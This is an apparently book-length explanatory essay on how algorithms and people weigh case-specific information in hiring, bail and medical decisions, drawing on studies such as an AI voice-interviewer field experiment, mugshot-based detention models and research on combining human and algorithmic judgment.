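Many employers avoid structured interviews, largely because interviewers dislike losing their autonomy. *Predictive Validity of Interviewer Post-interview Notes on Candidates’ Job Outcomes* examined a compromise at a Chinese IT company, where interviewers did not have to ask fixed questions but had to reach conclusions about the abilities identified by a job analysis. The study found that these interviews predicted job performance. Some of the benefit of structure may therefore come from making interviewers judge something relevant, even if they choose their own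 questions.

### An AI interviewer and a human recruiter

Even if people are poor at weighing what they hear in an interview, they may still be needed to conduct it. An applicant may explain a gap in her work history only because the interviewer noticed it and asked. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) tested whether an AI voice agent could conduct interviews instead. The agent is a program that converts an applicant's speech to text, composes a reply with a language model and speaks it aloud.

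The 2025 version of *Voice AI in Firms* has the fuller account of the experiment, which took place in the Philippines between March and June 2025. The recruitment company that took part hires customer-service staff for large American and European firms. Of 70,884 applications, 67,056 were eligible. The company randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an AI interview and 13,557 to a human one, and let the remaining 13,396 choose.

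A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes. Both kinds of interviewer used the same guide, which covered up to 14 topics, such as the journey to work, shift patterns, career goals and previous jobs. Both could tailor follow-up questions to the applicant. Applicants who completed the interview then took a test of English and analytical skills.

The experiment varied whether a human or an AI collected information in the interview, but a human recruiter always decided whether to offer a job, after considering the transcript, the recording and the test results. In the human group, the recruiter who had done the interview made this decision, while in the AI group it was a recruiter who had never spoken to the applicant.

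| Share of all applicants who | Human interview | AI interview | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| were still employed a month after starting | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

All three differences are too large to be plausibly due to chance. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI*, named offers, job starts and retention as outcomes before the experiment began, so they did not choose them because the results favoured the AI. The 2026 version adds that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. After the experiment, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company, which had supplied the data but had no part in the analysis.

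The company's recruiters had not expected these results. In a survey, 61% predicted that AI interviews would be of lower quality, 48% expected them to reduce retention of new hires, and only 13% expected retention to improve.

The AI group had higher retention because more of its applicants got offers, and more of those who accepted went on to start the job (73%, compared with 69%). To start, they had to pass the client's checks, turn up and complete their training. Of the people who started, about 82% in both groups were still there a month later.

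In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian says the results fit "improved signal extraction", meaning that AI interviews brought out more of the information that matters. If recruiters had just been more generous to applicants interviewed by the AI, the extra people hired would probably have been less likely to start. Another possible explanation is that applicants learned more about the job, since interviews also covered its details, so those who accepted an offer may have been less likely to change their minds.

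### What the AI asked, and when it failed

Transcripts were available for 34,109 applications. Half of the AI interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. The median was nine topics for the AI and five for human recruiters.

However, covering more topics isn't always better. Human recruiters ended about 25% of their interviews early because the applicant failed to meet some requirement, while the AI ended about 7% for that reason. A recruiter who learns that an applicant lives too far away has no need to ask about her career goals. The AI and the recruiters were much closer on the share of interviews that opened and closed naturally, covered at least eight topics and kept the applicant engaged, at 42% and 39%. Topic coverage is also weaker evidence than the hiring outcomes because the preregistration didn't list it among the transcript measures.

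The technology failed in 7% of the AI's interviews, for example when the program crashed, and in another 5% the applicant refused to go on talking to an AI. The AI still did better overall on offers, starts and retention, in a comparison that includes everyone assigned to each group, even these applicants.

Jabarian and Henkel also measured how applicants spoke. In human interviews, recruiters made more offers to applicants who had more exchanges with the interviewer, and fewer to those who often said things like "mm-hm". AI interviews had more exchanges and fewer responses like "mm-hm". But human recruiters were better at drawing out a rich vocabulary, which was also associated with more offers, Jabarian told *Chicago Booth Review* ("Are AI Interviews Better?", 2025).

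All these findings show what recruiters reward, which may differ from what makes someone good at the job. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* warns that a fluent conversation can still reward a way of speaking unrelated to job performance. That risk is smaller here than for an accountant, because a call-centre worker has to speak well.

In the 2026 version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel give a more general explanation for the AI's success, which they call "controlled variance". Recruiters each ask slightly different things, so what applicants reveal depends partly on who interviews them. The AI was more consistent but still responded to each person's answers. If this explanation is right, the AI reduced noise in the information before anyone used it to make a decision.

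### Collecting information and weighing it

Recruiters scored interviews conducted by the AI slightly higher than their own, with averages of 2.01 and 1.90 on a three-point scale, but they relied less on the scores from the AI interviews. Jabarian and Henkel estimated how many percentage points each score added to or took from the chance of an offer for applicants who came to a recruitment centre in person.

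| Effect of a score one standard deviation higher | Recruiter's own interview | AI interview |
|---|---|---|
| Interview score | 10.0 | 7.1 |
| Language test score | 11.5 | 13.7 |

Recruiters may have distrusted interviews they hadn't conducted, or felt that they had learned something from meeting an applicant that they couldn't learn from a recording. At the recruitment centres, they met applicants in the human group face to face, while applicants in the AI group talked to the program by telephone. A recruiter could therefore get private information from her own interview about how someone dressed, made eye contact or behaved in the waiting room.

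Recruiters who lacked these impressions hired people who were slightly more likely to start the job and just as likely to stay. This suggests that an employer filling entry-level customer-service jobs can do without the impressions. They may still have had some value, because the AI's more consistent questions could have made up for their loss.

Hiring took longer when recruiters worked from a recording. Among people who applied remotely and got the job, the median time from first interview contact to offer was 6.7 days with an AI interviewer and 2.6 days with a human one. The AI could interview people at any hour, but a recruiter still had to find time to review their answers.

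The experiment shows that a machine can collect the information from a job interview and record it in a form that others can use. Much of what would once have stayed in the recruiter's head was recorded in the applicant's own words, in a transcript that a model could also have been given.

But no model made a hiring decision in this experiment, so the results don't show that a model could weigh the answers as well as a recruiter. An applicant might say that she left her last two jobs to care for her father, who has since recovered. The AI can ask about the gap and record her answer. Somebody still has to judge whether that answer makes her more or less likely to stay, and human recruiters made such judgments in all three groups.

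To test whether a model could do it, the company would have to give the same transcripts and test scores to recruiters for a random half of applicants and to a model for the rest. It would then compare how many of the people hired from each half started, stayed and did the job well. Employers have not waited for such evidence, and Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) write in *A Brave New World of Hiring* that AI algorithms are already widely used to assess applicants' answers to interview questions.

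## How much case-specific information can become a model feature

The transcripts from the hiring experiment record much of what a recruiter would once have only remembered. Such information can become a model feature only if someone records the same fact in the same form for everyone. The model then needs enough past cases with known outcomes to learn how much the fact matters. The six kinds of extra information differ widely in how easily they meet these conditions.

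| Kind of information | Can a model use it? | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| On file, but left out | Yes | Little, beyond testing whether it helps | Coded fields from the bail reports explained almost none of the better judges' advantage. In Virginia, many more inputs raised AUC only from 0.58 to 0.59 |
| Text and speech | Increasingly | Somebody has to write it down or record it | Findings from radiology reports improved on predictions from the X-ray alone |
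| Appearance and behaviour | Yes, from photographs | The model may learn people's prejudices | Judges in one county reacted to faces more than the risk of rearrest seemed to justify |
| Rare facts | Easy to record, hard to learn from | Around a million past cases, or reliance on general knowledge | Arithmetic, but no direct test |
| Available help | In part | Trials that compare outcomes with and without the help | Very little |
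| Facts that matter for other goals | The fact can be a feature, but data can't show how much it should count | Somebody has to make a moral choice | Virginia's judges spared young people whose age had raised their scores |

### Mugshots and detention decisions

A judge's impression of a defendant is hard to put into words, but a photograph records part of what she reacts to. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) studied 51,751 arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, between 2017 and early 2020. They trained one model to predict whether a judge would detain the defendant, using the charge, criminal record, age and gender. A second model made the same prediction using only the pixels of the mugshot.

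Together, the two models had an AUC of 0.78, and the mugshot model alone had 0.625. Since guessing gives 0.5, the mugshot model's gain over guessing was 0.125, about 45% of the combined gain of 0.28. The models explained 11% of the variation in the decisions, and the mugshot accounted for 3 of those 11 points, or about 27%. Judges detained the quarter of defendants whose faces the model rated least favourable 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter it rated most favourable. The difference in detention rates between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was only 4.8 points.

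Race, skin colour, age, gender and the facial features psychologists had already studied, such as looking trustworthy, explained only 22% of the variation in the mugshot model's predictions. To find out what else the model was using, Ludwig and Mullainathan generated artificial faces and altered each one until its predicted chance of detention rose or fell, changing as little else as possible. They showed the pairs to members of the public, who guessed which face the model rated as more likely to be detained. With feedback, participants learned to guess correctly nearly 70% of the time, and they then described the difference they had noticed.

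Many participants said that one face looked better groomed. The researchers then made new pairs of faces that were equally well groomed, and participants noticed that one face was heavier, meaning wider and fuller. Judges were more likely to release people with either trait. Detention rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the best- and worst-groomed quarters of defendants, and by 7 points between those with the heaviest and least heavy faces.

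Fifteen staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society did not seem to know about these patterns. When asked how judges decide, they mentioned nothing about appearance except race. Yet when they guessed from real mugshots whom a judge had detained, their 360 guesses explained about as much of the judges' decisions as the model did. The guesses and the model together explained about twice as much as either alone, so they seem to rely on different features of the photographs.

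#### Whether the face predicted rearrest

Judges might have been right to react to faces if faces were a guide to risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan tested this by comparing how strongly the mugshot model's predictions were related to detention and to rearrest:

- When the face-based chance of detention was 10 points higher, judges detained 7.0 points more often.
- When a defendant's predicted risk of rearrest was 10 points higher, judges detained 6.1 points more often.
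- So if judges used faces only as a guide to risk, a face-based prediction 10 points higher should have meant a risk of rearrest about 11.4 points higher.
- Among the people judges released, it meant a rearrest rate only 6.1 points higher.

The face therefore did predict rearrest, but only about half as strongly as it would have needed to in order to justify the judges' reactions. The relationship might have been stronger among detained people, whose behaviour nobody could observe, but it would have had to be nearly five times as strong among them to justify those reactions. Police may also be quicker to arrest people who look a certain way, which would make faces seem more informative than they are. The researchers tentatively conclude that the judges were making a mistake.

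This test used the model's prediction from the whole face, so it doesn't show whether grooming or a heavy face predicts rearrest. It also didn't hold criminal record constant, so it doesn't show that a photograph would improve a risk score that already includes the record.

Some evidence suggests that being well groomed and being heavy-faced themselves influence decisions. In an experiment, participants played the part of a judge and saw artificial mugshots with randomly assigned criminal records. They were more likely to detain people whom the researchers had made look less well groomed or less heavy-faced. But the participants were members of the public making hypothetical choices.

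A court could easily add mugshots to a model's inputs. But a model trained on judges' decisions would learn to recommend detention for people who look dishevelled. Training it on arrests would avoid copying judges, though the model might then copy how police react to people's appearance.

### Findings from written reports

Text is more promising, because it contains facts as well as impressions. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLLLM*, trained a small language model to find facts in a document that add something to a prediction another model or person has already made. In their medical test, an image model had estimated from an X-ray whether the patient's heart was working badly, and the document was the radiologist's written report. The method has four steps:

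1. A language model lists the findings it comes across in the reports, such as an enlarged heart, and the researchers drop those that appear too rarely.
2. The language model checks every report for each remaining finding, which produces a table of yes-or-no features.
3. A statistical model estimates how much each finding improves on the image model's prediction.
4. The researchers train the language model to name the smallest set of findings that gives the greatest improvement for each patient.

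To check that this works, the researchers created an artificial version of the task with a known answer. They used a formula to produce both the outcome and the first prediction, but left two findings out of the prediction: fluid in the lungs and fluid around them. The trained model scored 0.67 (1 is perfect) at identifying which patients had the missing findings, while the same model without training scored 0.42. The untrained model often named plausible findings but assigned them to the wrong patients.

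In the real task, blood tests showed which patients had heart trouble. The findings from the reports improved on the image model's predictions by more than chance could explain. They also did about as well as a language model that predicted the outcome directly from the full report, so reducing the text to a short list of findings lost little.

The method can miss things an expert would notice. When Guo and colleagues reviewed individual cases with two doctors, a cardiologist pointed out that one patient had a history of heart problems that was missing from the model's output. Both doctors thought most of the other findings made medical sense, but they discussed only six patients in total.

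The findings also helped people who had the whole text. In another test, 232 members of the public judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic, after seeing the opinion of one group of raters. They were right 49.8% of the time without further help and 60.9% when the trained model pointed out what the raters might have missed. A direct prediction from another model did not help them.

None of these tests compared the text with a list of recorded facts such as age, previous illnesses and current medicines. They show that reports can improve a prediction made from an image, but they don't show how much case notes would add to a score like the PSA, which already uses recorded facts. The radiology reports also came from experts who had examined the images. A language model can turn an expert's observations into features only if the expert writes them down. If a probation officer notices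 that someone has stopped mentioning his job but records only "attended appointment", no method can recover that observation from the file.

Text can also carry information that a model isn't supposed to use. In *Write It Like You See It* (2022), Hammaad Adam and colleagues removed explicit references to race from clinical notes and found that models could still identify patients' race, although human experts could not. Models trained on the edited notes could also reproduce existing biases in treatment. Police reports might cause similar problems if officers describe the same behaviour as "agitated" in one neighbourhood and "upset" in another. A short list of findings is easier to check for such bias than a prediction from the full text, but a finding such as "aggressive manner" may still depend on who wrote the report.

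### A fact found in one case in 10,000

The first step of this method filters out uncommon findings because the data contain too few examples to estimate their effect. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of these findings may matter to experts. Any model that learns from past cases has the same difficulty with broken-leg cues.

Suppose that one defendant in 10,000 is due to have an operation on the morning of the hearing, and that half of such defendants miss court. A court with 50,000 past cases would have about five examples. The standard error of a rate p estimated from n cases is

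√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With p at 0.5 and n at 5, this is about 0.22, or 22 percentage points. The rate at which these people miss court could therefore easily be 20% or 80% in the data when the true rate is 50%.

| Past cases | Expected examples | Standard error of a 50% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5 | 22 points |
| 500,000 | 50 | 7 points |
| 5,000,000 | 500 | 2 points |

A court would need about 96 examples to estimate the rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. Finding that many would take about 960,000 past cases, more than the 746,525 used to develop the PSA.

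There may be even fewer than five useful examples. A judge who hears about the operation will probably move the hearing so the defendant won't miss it. If judges do this in four of the five cases, only one shows what happens when nobody acts on the information. A model can therefore learn less about a rare fact from past records if people usually responded to it sensibly.

A model designed to pick up rare facts would also pick up many that don't matter. Suppose 20% of defendants miss court, and an irrelevant fact applies to five defendants. There is about a 6% chance that at least three of the five will miss court. Among 1,000 such facts, about 60 would look important by luck.

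Leaving out every rare fact also has a drawback, because together these facts apply to many defendants. If 1,000 different facts each apply to one defendant in 10,000, and they occur independently, about 10% of defendants have at least one.

One remedy is to group similar facts into a broader category. For example, a court could count operations, dialysis appointments and hospital births as "medical treatment on the day of the hearing". If the category contained 20 facts, 50,000 cases would provide about 100 examples, and the standard error would fall to 5 points. But the estimate would be an average, so it would be too low for a woman in labour and too high for a man with a short appointment he could move.

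### Whether a language model's general knowledge could help

People don't need 100 examples to realise that surgery may keep someone from a hearing, because they know what surgery involves. Language models have learned a lot about such things from text written for other purposes, so they might be able to adjust a prediction for a fact that rarely appears in a court's own records.

General knowledge is probably a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size. Almost anyone would expect a defendant who is having an operation to be more likely to miss a hearing. Whether the operation raises the chance from 20% to 40% or to 90% depends on local details, such as whether the defendant's lawyer can ask for a new date by telephone.

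Suppose 50% of defendants with an operation miss court, but a language model guesses 80%, and the court gives that guess the same weight as 20 past cases. If the court has five real cases and the defendant missed court in two of them, the combined estimate is (16 + 2) ÷ 25, or 72%. This is further from the true rate than the 40% from the real cases alone. If the language model had guessed 55%, the combined estimate would have been 52%, much closer than the real cases alone. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the quality of the guess, and five cases are too few to check it.

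A court could still check many such guesses together. It might collect 1,000 past cases that each involved a different rare fact, ask the language model for a probability in each, and compare the average with the share of defendants who went on to miss court. If the average was 50%, the standard error of that share would be under 2 percentage points. The court could also check whether defendants with high estimates missed court more often than those with low ones, which would show whether the model can distinguish the facts that matter. Judges could make predictions for the same cases, which would show whether they interpret rare facts better than the model does.

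### A fixed list or a question chosen for each person

Even an algorithm with hundreds of features uses the same list for everyone, while a judge or doctor can ask each person something different. In *The Value of Context*, Iakovlev and Liang (2024) use a mathematical model to work out when this flexibility is worth more than a long list of features.

In their model, n yes-or-no facts determine a person's true value y, such as how ill a patient is:

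y = f(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Both evaluators receive standard facts, such as a patient's symptoms and test results. The algorithm also receives a large, fixed share of the other facts, while the human learns a smaller share chosen for the person being evaluated. Each evaluator then predicts the average value of y among everyone who matches the facts it has. To give the human evaluator the best chance, Iakovlev and Liang assume that a conversation always reveals the facts that most help the person being evaluated.

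They show that the algorithm is still the better choice if the person wants an accurate evaluation and has no idea in advance which of the other facts matter or in what direction. If the human learns 10% of the facts and the algorithm 90%, the result holds under fairly mild conditions with as few as 14 facts.

Suppose, for example, that fourteen yes-or-no facts describe a person. They can combine in 16,384 ways, and a coin toss sets the true value for each combination at −1 or 1. A human who learns one fact is left with 8,192 possible combinations, while an algorithm that has 12 facts is left with four. The human's prediction is the average of 8,192 values, which will be very close to zero whichever fact she asks about, so it hardly changes. The algorithm's prediction is the average of four values, which is often far from zero, so it is much more informative about the person.

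The human can win when these conditions fail:

- **Only a few facts matter.** If ten facts determine how well an applicant would do a job and an interview can cover all ten, the algorithm's longer list gives it no advantage.
- **The effect of a fact is already known.** Iakovlev and Liang give the example of a patient with a possible thyroid condition who lived near Chernobyl at the time of the 1986 nuclear disaster. The patient knows that this matters and can tell the doctor, but an algorithm without that feature can't use it.
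- **The person would rather avoid risk than have an accurate evaluation.** An applicant whose pay depends on the evaluation may prefer an evaluator who knows less, because her estimates will stay closer to the average.

A broken leg falls under the second of these exceptions, since everyone knows it will probably keep someone from going to the cinema. The result is therefore a reason to doubt that a conversation will reveal something useful when nobody knows what to look for, but not a reason to ignore a fact whose importance is obvious.

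The mathematics also leaves out the main difficulty with rare facts, which is that an algorithm has few examples to learn from. It assumes that every combination of facts is equally common, so each fact is true of half the population, and that both evaluators can interpret every combination correctly. With 14 facts, the PSA's 746,525 development cases would provide about 46 examples of each combination. With 30 facts, there would be more than a billion combinations, and most would have no examples. A real algorithm would have to estimate their outcomes from similar combinations, and some of those estimates would be wrong.

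The assumptions are generous to the human too, since she combines what she learns without error, while interviewers and bail judges often make mistakes. Iakovlev and Liang also exclude cases where the human has information that an algorithm could never receive, so their result concerns how to choose among facts that either evaluator could use.

### Help that has not yet been given

Suppose a court starts to record whether a defendant's relatives have offered to drive him to the hearing. In a model, an offer may predict higher attendance, but this doesn't show that the lift causes defendants to attend. People with helpful relatives may have more settled lives and would often have attended anyway.

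The court could test whether lifts reduce missed hearings by offering them to a random half of 400 defendants who have no transport. If 60 of the 200 without a lift missed court and 30 of the 200 with one did, the lift would have halved the rate. A model could then estimate each defendant's risk with and without a lift, which is closer to what the judge needs to know.

Few courts have run such trials for each kind of help they can offer, and some kinds are hard to list in advance. A free place in a treatment programme can be taken within days, so the feature would need constant updating. A sister may not offer to take her brother in until the hearing, where the judge can ask her about it immediately.

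### Limits that better records do not remove

#### Legal bars

When a model uses a short list of features, its designer can obey a ban on using race by leaving race off the list. This no longer works when the model uses images or text. Ludwig and Mullainathan could predict a person's race almost perfectly from a mugshot, so giving a model the photograph effectively gives it the person's race. The court would then have to test whether the predictions treat racial groups differently for reasons the law forbids.

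Some information may be unacceptable to use even if it improves accuracy and the law allows it. The researchers note that one could argue it is never ethical to base a decision on someone's face. A better model can't resolve that objection, which would also apply to a judge who looks at the defendant.

#### People who learn what to say

A feature can become less predictive once people know that it affects their score. Suppose 100 defendants truthfully tell a pretrial officer that they have a job, and 10 miss court. Others then learn that having a job lowers the score, and 50 of them falsely claim to have one. If 15 of those 50 miss court, the rate among people who say they have a job rises from 10% to about 17%, and the feature becomes a less accurate guide to the risk of those who told the truth.

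The court could ask for payslips, but that takes staff time and penalises people who work for cash. A judge can ask an unexpected question about the job, though defendants and their lawyers will learn to prepare for the questions she usually asks.

Iakovlev and Liang also consider people who choose which facts to reveal, and find that their main result still holds. But in their model nobody can lie, so it covers an applicant who leaves out a failed job but not an applicant who invents a successful one.

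#### Privacy

A fixed list of features requires the same information about everyone, including those for whom it makes no difference. If a history of mental illness would change the decision for 30 defendants in 1,000, using it as a feature requires collecting that information for all 1,000. A judge could limit the question to cases where something suggests that it matters.

Iakovlev and Liang's examples of facts outside the usual list include a patient's finances, religious practices and genetic data, and a job applicant's sleep patterns measured by a wearable device. A list long enough to include such facts could become intrusive. People may be willing to tell a doctor these things in private but not to have them stored in a database. If they respond by avoiding the doctor, the records will become less complete.

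#### Outcomes that stay unpredictable

The Fragile Families Challenge tested how much a very large number of features could improve predictions about people's lives. It used data from a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child around 2000. Researchers received nearly 13,000 variables collected up to the time the child was nine and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted.

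In *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020), Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported that the best of the 160 participating teams explained about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and only about 5% in each of the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well.

The teams had outcomes for only about 2,100 families to learn from, so a larger study might do better, but it would not remove every source of error. In a follow-up, *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (2024), Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why their lives had been hard to predict. They distinguish errors caused by having too few examples from those that would remain even if a model made the best possible use of its inputs. Errors of the second kind can arise because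 the survey left out important information, some of which an interviewer might discover. They can also arise from later events. If a child's father dies when she is 12, the data recorded when she was nine will not include it, and an interviewer at that time could not have known about it either.

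## Designing the human part of the decision

Some useful facts will be missing from a model's data however good the records become, so a court or an employer has to choose how to take them into account. It could ask the judge or recruiter for her own prediction, let her override the model, or ask her only for the fact that the model lacks. Some of these options add much more noise to the decision than others.

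### What to ask the person for

In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) compared two ways of asking people for a judgment that an algorithm then uses as an extra input. One is to ask for a direct forecast, such as the chance that a defendant will miss court. The other is to ask for a "private information adjustment", which is how much the algorithm's forecast should change to account for information that the person has and the algorithm doesn't use.

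A judge who forecasts directly has to weigh everything, including the criminal record, which the algorithm has already weighed more consistently. Her forecast therefore contains noise from how she reads both the record and her private information. If she instead adjusts the algorithm's forecast, her adjustment contains noise only from how she reads the private information.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the facts missing from a model typically move a defendant's true risk by 10 percentage points in either direction. The judge's reading of those facts is typically off by 5 points, and her reading of the recorded facts by 15. If the errors are independent and the algorithm gives her answer the best possible weight, the share of the squared error from the missing facts that her answer removes is

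10² ÷ (10² + the sum of her squared errors)

For a direct forecast, this share is 100 ÷ (100 + 25 + 225), or 29%. For an adjustment, it is 100 ÷ (100 + 25), or 80%. If her reading of the private information is off by 20 points instead of 5, the shares fall to 14% for the forecast and 20% for the adjustment, so the choice of question matters less.

Ibrahim and colleagues proved that the advantage of the adjustment follows this pattern and disappears for a perfectly consistent forecaster. Their experiments with students and online workers supported the predictions, but nobody has shown that the gain would be as large for judges or recruiters.

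An ordinary override has the same weakness as a direct forecast. A probation officer who reclassifies someone as high risk replaces the score with her view of the whole case, including the criminal history that the score already covers.

The court could go further and ask the judge only for the fact, such as "he lost his flat on Tuesday", and use a formula to calculate how much it counts. This removes the judge's errors about the size of the effect, but it works only if someone has the data to estimate that size. For a very rare fact, the court still needs the judge's opinion about how much it matters.

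### Splitting the difference with a model

People who see a model's prediction often settle on a number between it and their own. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) calls this naïve advice weighting when the person gives the model the same weight every time, whether or not she has information the model lacks.

The table shows two invented defendants and a judge who always settles on a risk estimate halfway between the model's and her own. She knows nothing unusual about the first, but overestimates his risk. The second has just lost his housing, which the model doesn't take into account.

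| | First defendant | Second defendant |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of missing court | 20% | 60% |
| Model's prediction | 20% | 20% |
| Judge's own prediction | 50% | 60% |
| Halfway between the two | 35% | 40% |
| Model's prediction, changed only for the lost housing | 20% | 60% |

The judge who goes halfway moves too far from the model in the first case and not far enough in the second. A different fixed weight would reduce one error and increase the other.

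Balakrishnan and colleagues found this habit in an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. The habit raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, showing participants which features the algorithm used, but not how it combined them, reduced error by 25%. In a third, the researchers reduced error by 34% by steering participants away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm.

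A list of the algorithm's features helps people see which of their reasons it does not already use. A judge who sees that housing is not on the list has grounds to adjust the prediction for it, but should not adjust it for prior missed hearings if those are listed. The Allegheny County call screeners who reran their tool to find out what changed the score were trying to reconstruct such a list.

The participants predicting product demand had a task that was easier in one respect than deciding bail, because they could tell what their private information was. A judge may not know whether her unease about a defendant comes from something he said or from his unwashed hair.

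### Explanations and recommendations

Many systems also explain their predictions, such as by showing which features raised the score most. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves that such an explanation cannot help an ideal decision-maker who already has the features and the prediction, because it is calculated from them. Real people may still benefit if they would otherwise overlook or misread a feature, but explanations did not significantly improve decisions in the experiments pooled by the meta-analysis discussed below. An explanation of a pretrial score also can't reveal that the defendant has lost his flat if the algorithm doesn't have that information.

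A recommendation has a much clearer effect than a prediction. It proposes what to do rather than estimating what will happen, so somebody has to choose the level of risk at which the advice changes. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separated the two effects with a natural experiment in Kentucky, where judges had access to risk predictions before they received any recommendations.

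From March 2011 to June 2013, Kentucky's pretrial officers used the same checklist to rate defendants as low, moderate or high risk, and could tell the judge the rating by telephone. A law that took effect in June 2011 recommended that judges not require money bail from low- or moderate-risk defendants, and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason, which in practice could be a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk".

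Albright compared changes in bail decisions for defendants who came under the recommendation and those who didn't, using about 131,000 cases. Decisions not to require money rose by about 50% among low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some of this rise might have come from another part of the law, which required judges to consider the risk level. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases, and concluded that the recommendation itself accounted for a rise of 30% to 40% among defendants near the cutoff.

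Even defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had none of the listed risk factors became about 15 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. Judges almost certainly did not need the algorithm to recognise that these people were low-risk.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. In a simple version of the argument, a judge compares two costs to herself:

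cost of requiring bail = chance that the defendant stays in jail × cost of detaining him

cost of not requiring it = chance of misconduct × blame if it happens

Suppose that 60% of defendants can't pay bail and that the judge rates the harm of detaining someone at 10, so requiring bail has an expected harm of 6. If she expects blame rated at 50 for a lenient decision that goes wrong, she will require bail whenever the risk is above 12%. If a recommendation reduces the blame to 30, her threshold rises to 20%. A defendant with a 15% risk now goes home without paying, although nobody has changed their estimate of his risk.

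The results fit this explanation but don't rule out others. The advice came from the legislature, and some judges may have followed it out of respect for the law. Having to give a reason, however brief, may also have discouraged overrides.

The Kentucky cutoff was a policy choice. The state recommended leniency for risk scores below 14, the low and moderate range, which covered about 90% of cases. Before the law, judges had set bail without requiring money in only 32% of cases. Matching that rate would have required a cutoff of 4, and the state could have used either cutoff with the same predictions.

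If blame explains the effect, a recommendation can also discourage people from using what they know. A judge with good reason to release a defendant takes a greater personal risk by doing so when the recommendation is to detain. A court that mainly wants to reduce money bail might therefore add recommendations, while one that wants judges to use their private information might show only the prediction and the features.

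The choice can differ from case to case. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) developed a way to design recommendations that accounts for what a person would do without one, and tested it in an online simulation of hiring. One option is to send no recommendation, which makes sense when a recruiter's own choice is usually better than the algorithm's but she would abandon it if the algorithm disagreed.

### Sending some cases to a person

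In 2018, Madras and colleagues proposed another arrangement, called learning to defer, in which the algorithm decides some cases and passes the rest to a person. The designer uses past cases to estimate how often the model and the person are wrong about each kind of case, and sends the person the cases that she is less likely than the model to get wrong. The numbers below are invented.

| Kind of case (100 of each) | Model's errors | Person's errors | Who decides |
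|---|---|---|---|
| Long record on file | 10 | 20 | Model |
| Almost no record | 30 | 20 | Person |
| Some record | 24 | 26 | Model |

The model alone would make 64 errors and the person alone 66. Dividing the cases between them reduces the total to 54, although neither predicts any better than before.

A hospital might, for example, send a radiologist the chest X-rays that none of the algorithms tested by Alur and colleagues could tell apart. Agarwal and colleagues also supported dividing cases in an earlier version of their paper on the radiology experiment. They concluded in the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), that unless radiologists stop making the mistakes the study found, most cases should go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by AI.

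However, learning to defer is seriously limited in handling broken-leg cues because the rule that assigns cases can use only recorded features. It can't send a defendant to a judge on the grounds that he is having an operation tomorrow. It can send judges the kinds of case in which such facts are common, but it will miss most of these facts if they are spread evenly across all cases. A court could get round this by letting the defendant, his lawyer or a pretrial officer ask for a judge whenever they know of a relevant fact.

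The method also needs outcomes for cases that people decided in the past, so the problem of selective labels applies here too. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, add that finding the best assignment of cases can be computationally infeasible. They also note that either the person or the model makes each final judgment, so the method never combines a fact the judge knows with the model's prediction for the same case.

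### Giving discretion to people with a good record

A court could instead let only some judges override the model. The small group of judges in the mid-Atlantic city who did better than the risk score would be obvious candidates, but such judges are hard to identify reliably.

Suppose 35% of defendants whom the model would detain go on to miss court if released. One judge overrides the model to release 50 of them, and only 25% miss court. The standard error on her rate is about 6 percentage points, so her advantage could easily be luck. After 200 such releases the standard error would be about 3 points, but many judges will take years to reach that number. Even if all 62 judges in the city were equally skilled, about three would pass a test that each had a 5% chance of passing.

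Her record would also omit every override in which she detained someone the model would have released. If the court judged her only on the people she released, she could improve her record by detaining anyone she was unsure about. Angelova and colleagues avoided this by comparing judges with the score at the same release rate, but their method needs many judges who receive cases almost at random.

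The court could quickly test judges on old files with known outcomes. But the files would contain little of what a judge learns in the courtroom, so the test would mainly measure how well she uses recorded facts. A judge who is mediocre at assessing files but excellent at questioning defendants would fail it.

An employer can collect better evidence by hiring a few applicants at random from those a manager rejected against the model's advice, then comparing them with the people she preferred. The employer would have to accept some poor hires, and would need many randomly chosen hires to learn much about any one manager.

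### When a person and a model do better together

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination usually did better than people alone, but on average it did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses were in decision-making tasks, while results were more promising in tasks that involved creating something, such as text.

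In the meta-analysis, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so the AI systems were much weaker than today's. Many of the tasks also gave the person and the AI the same material, so people had little private information to contribute. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence that people often combine predictions badly, but weaker evidence about a judge who has information the model lacks.

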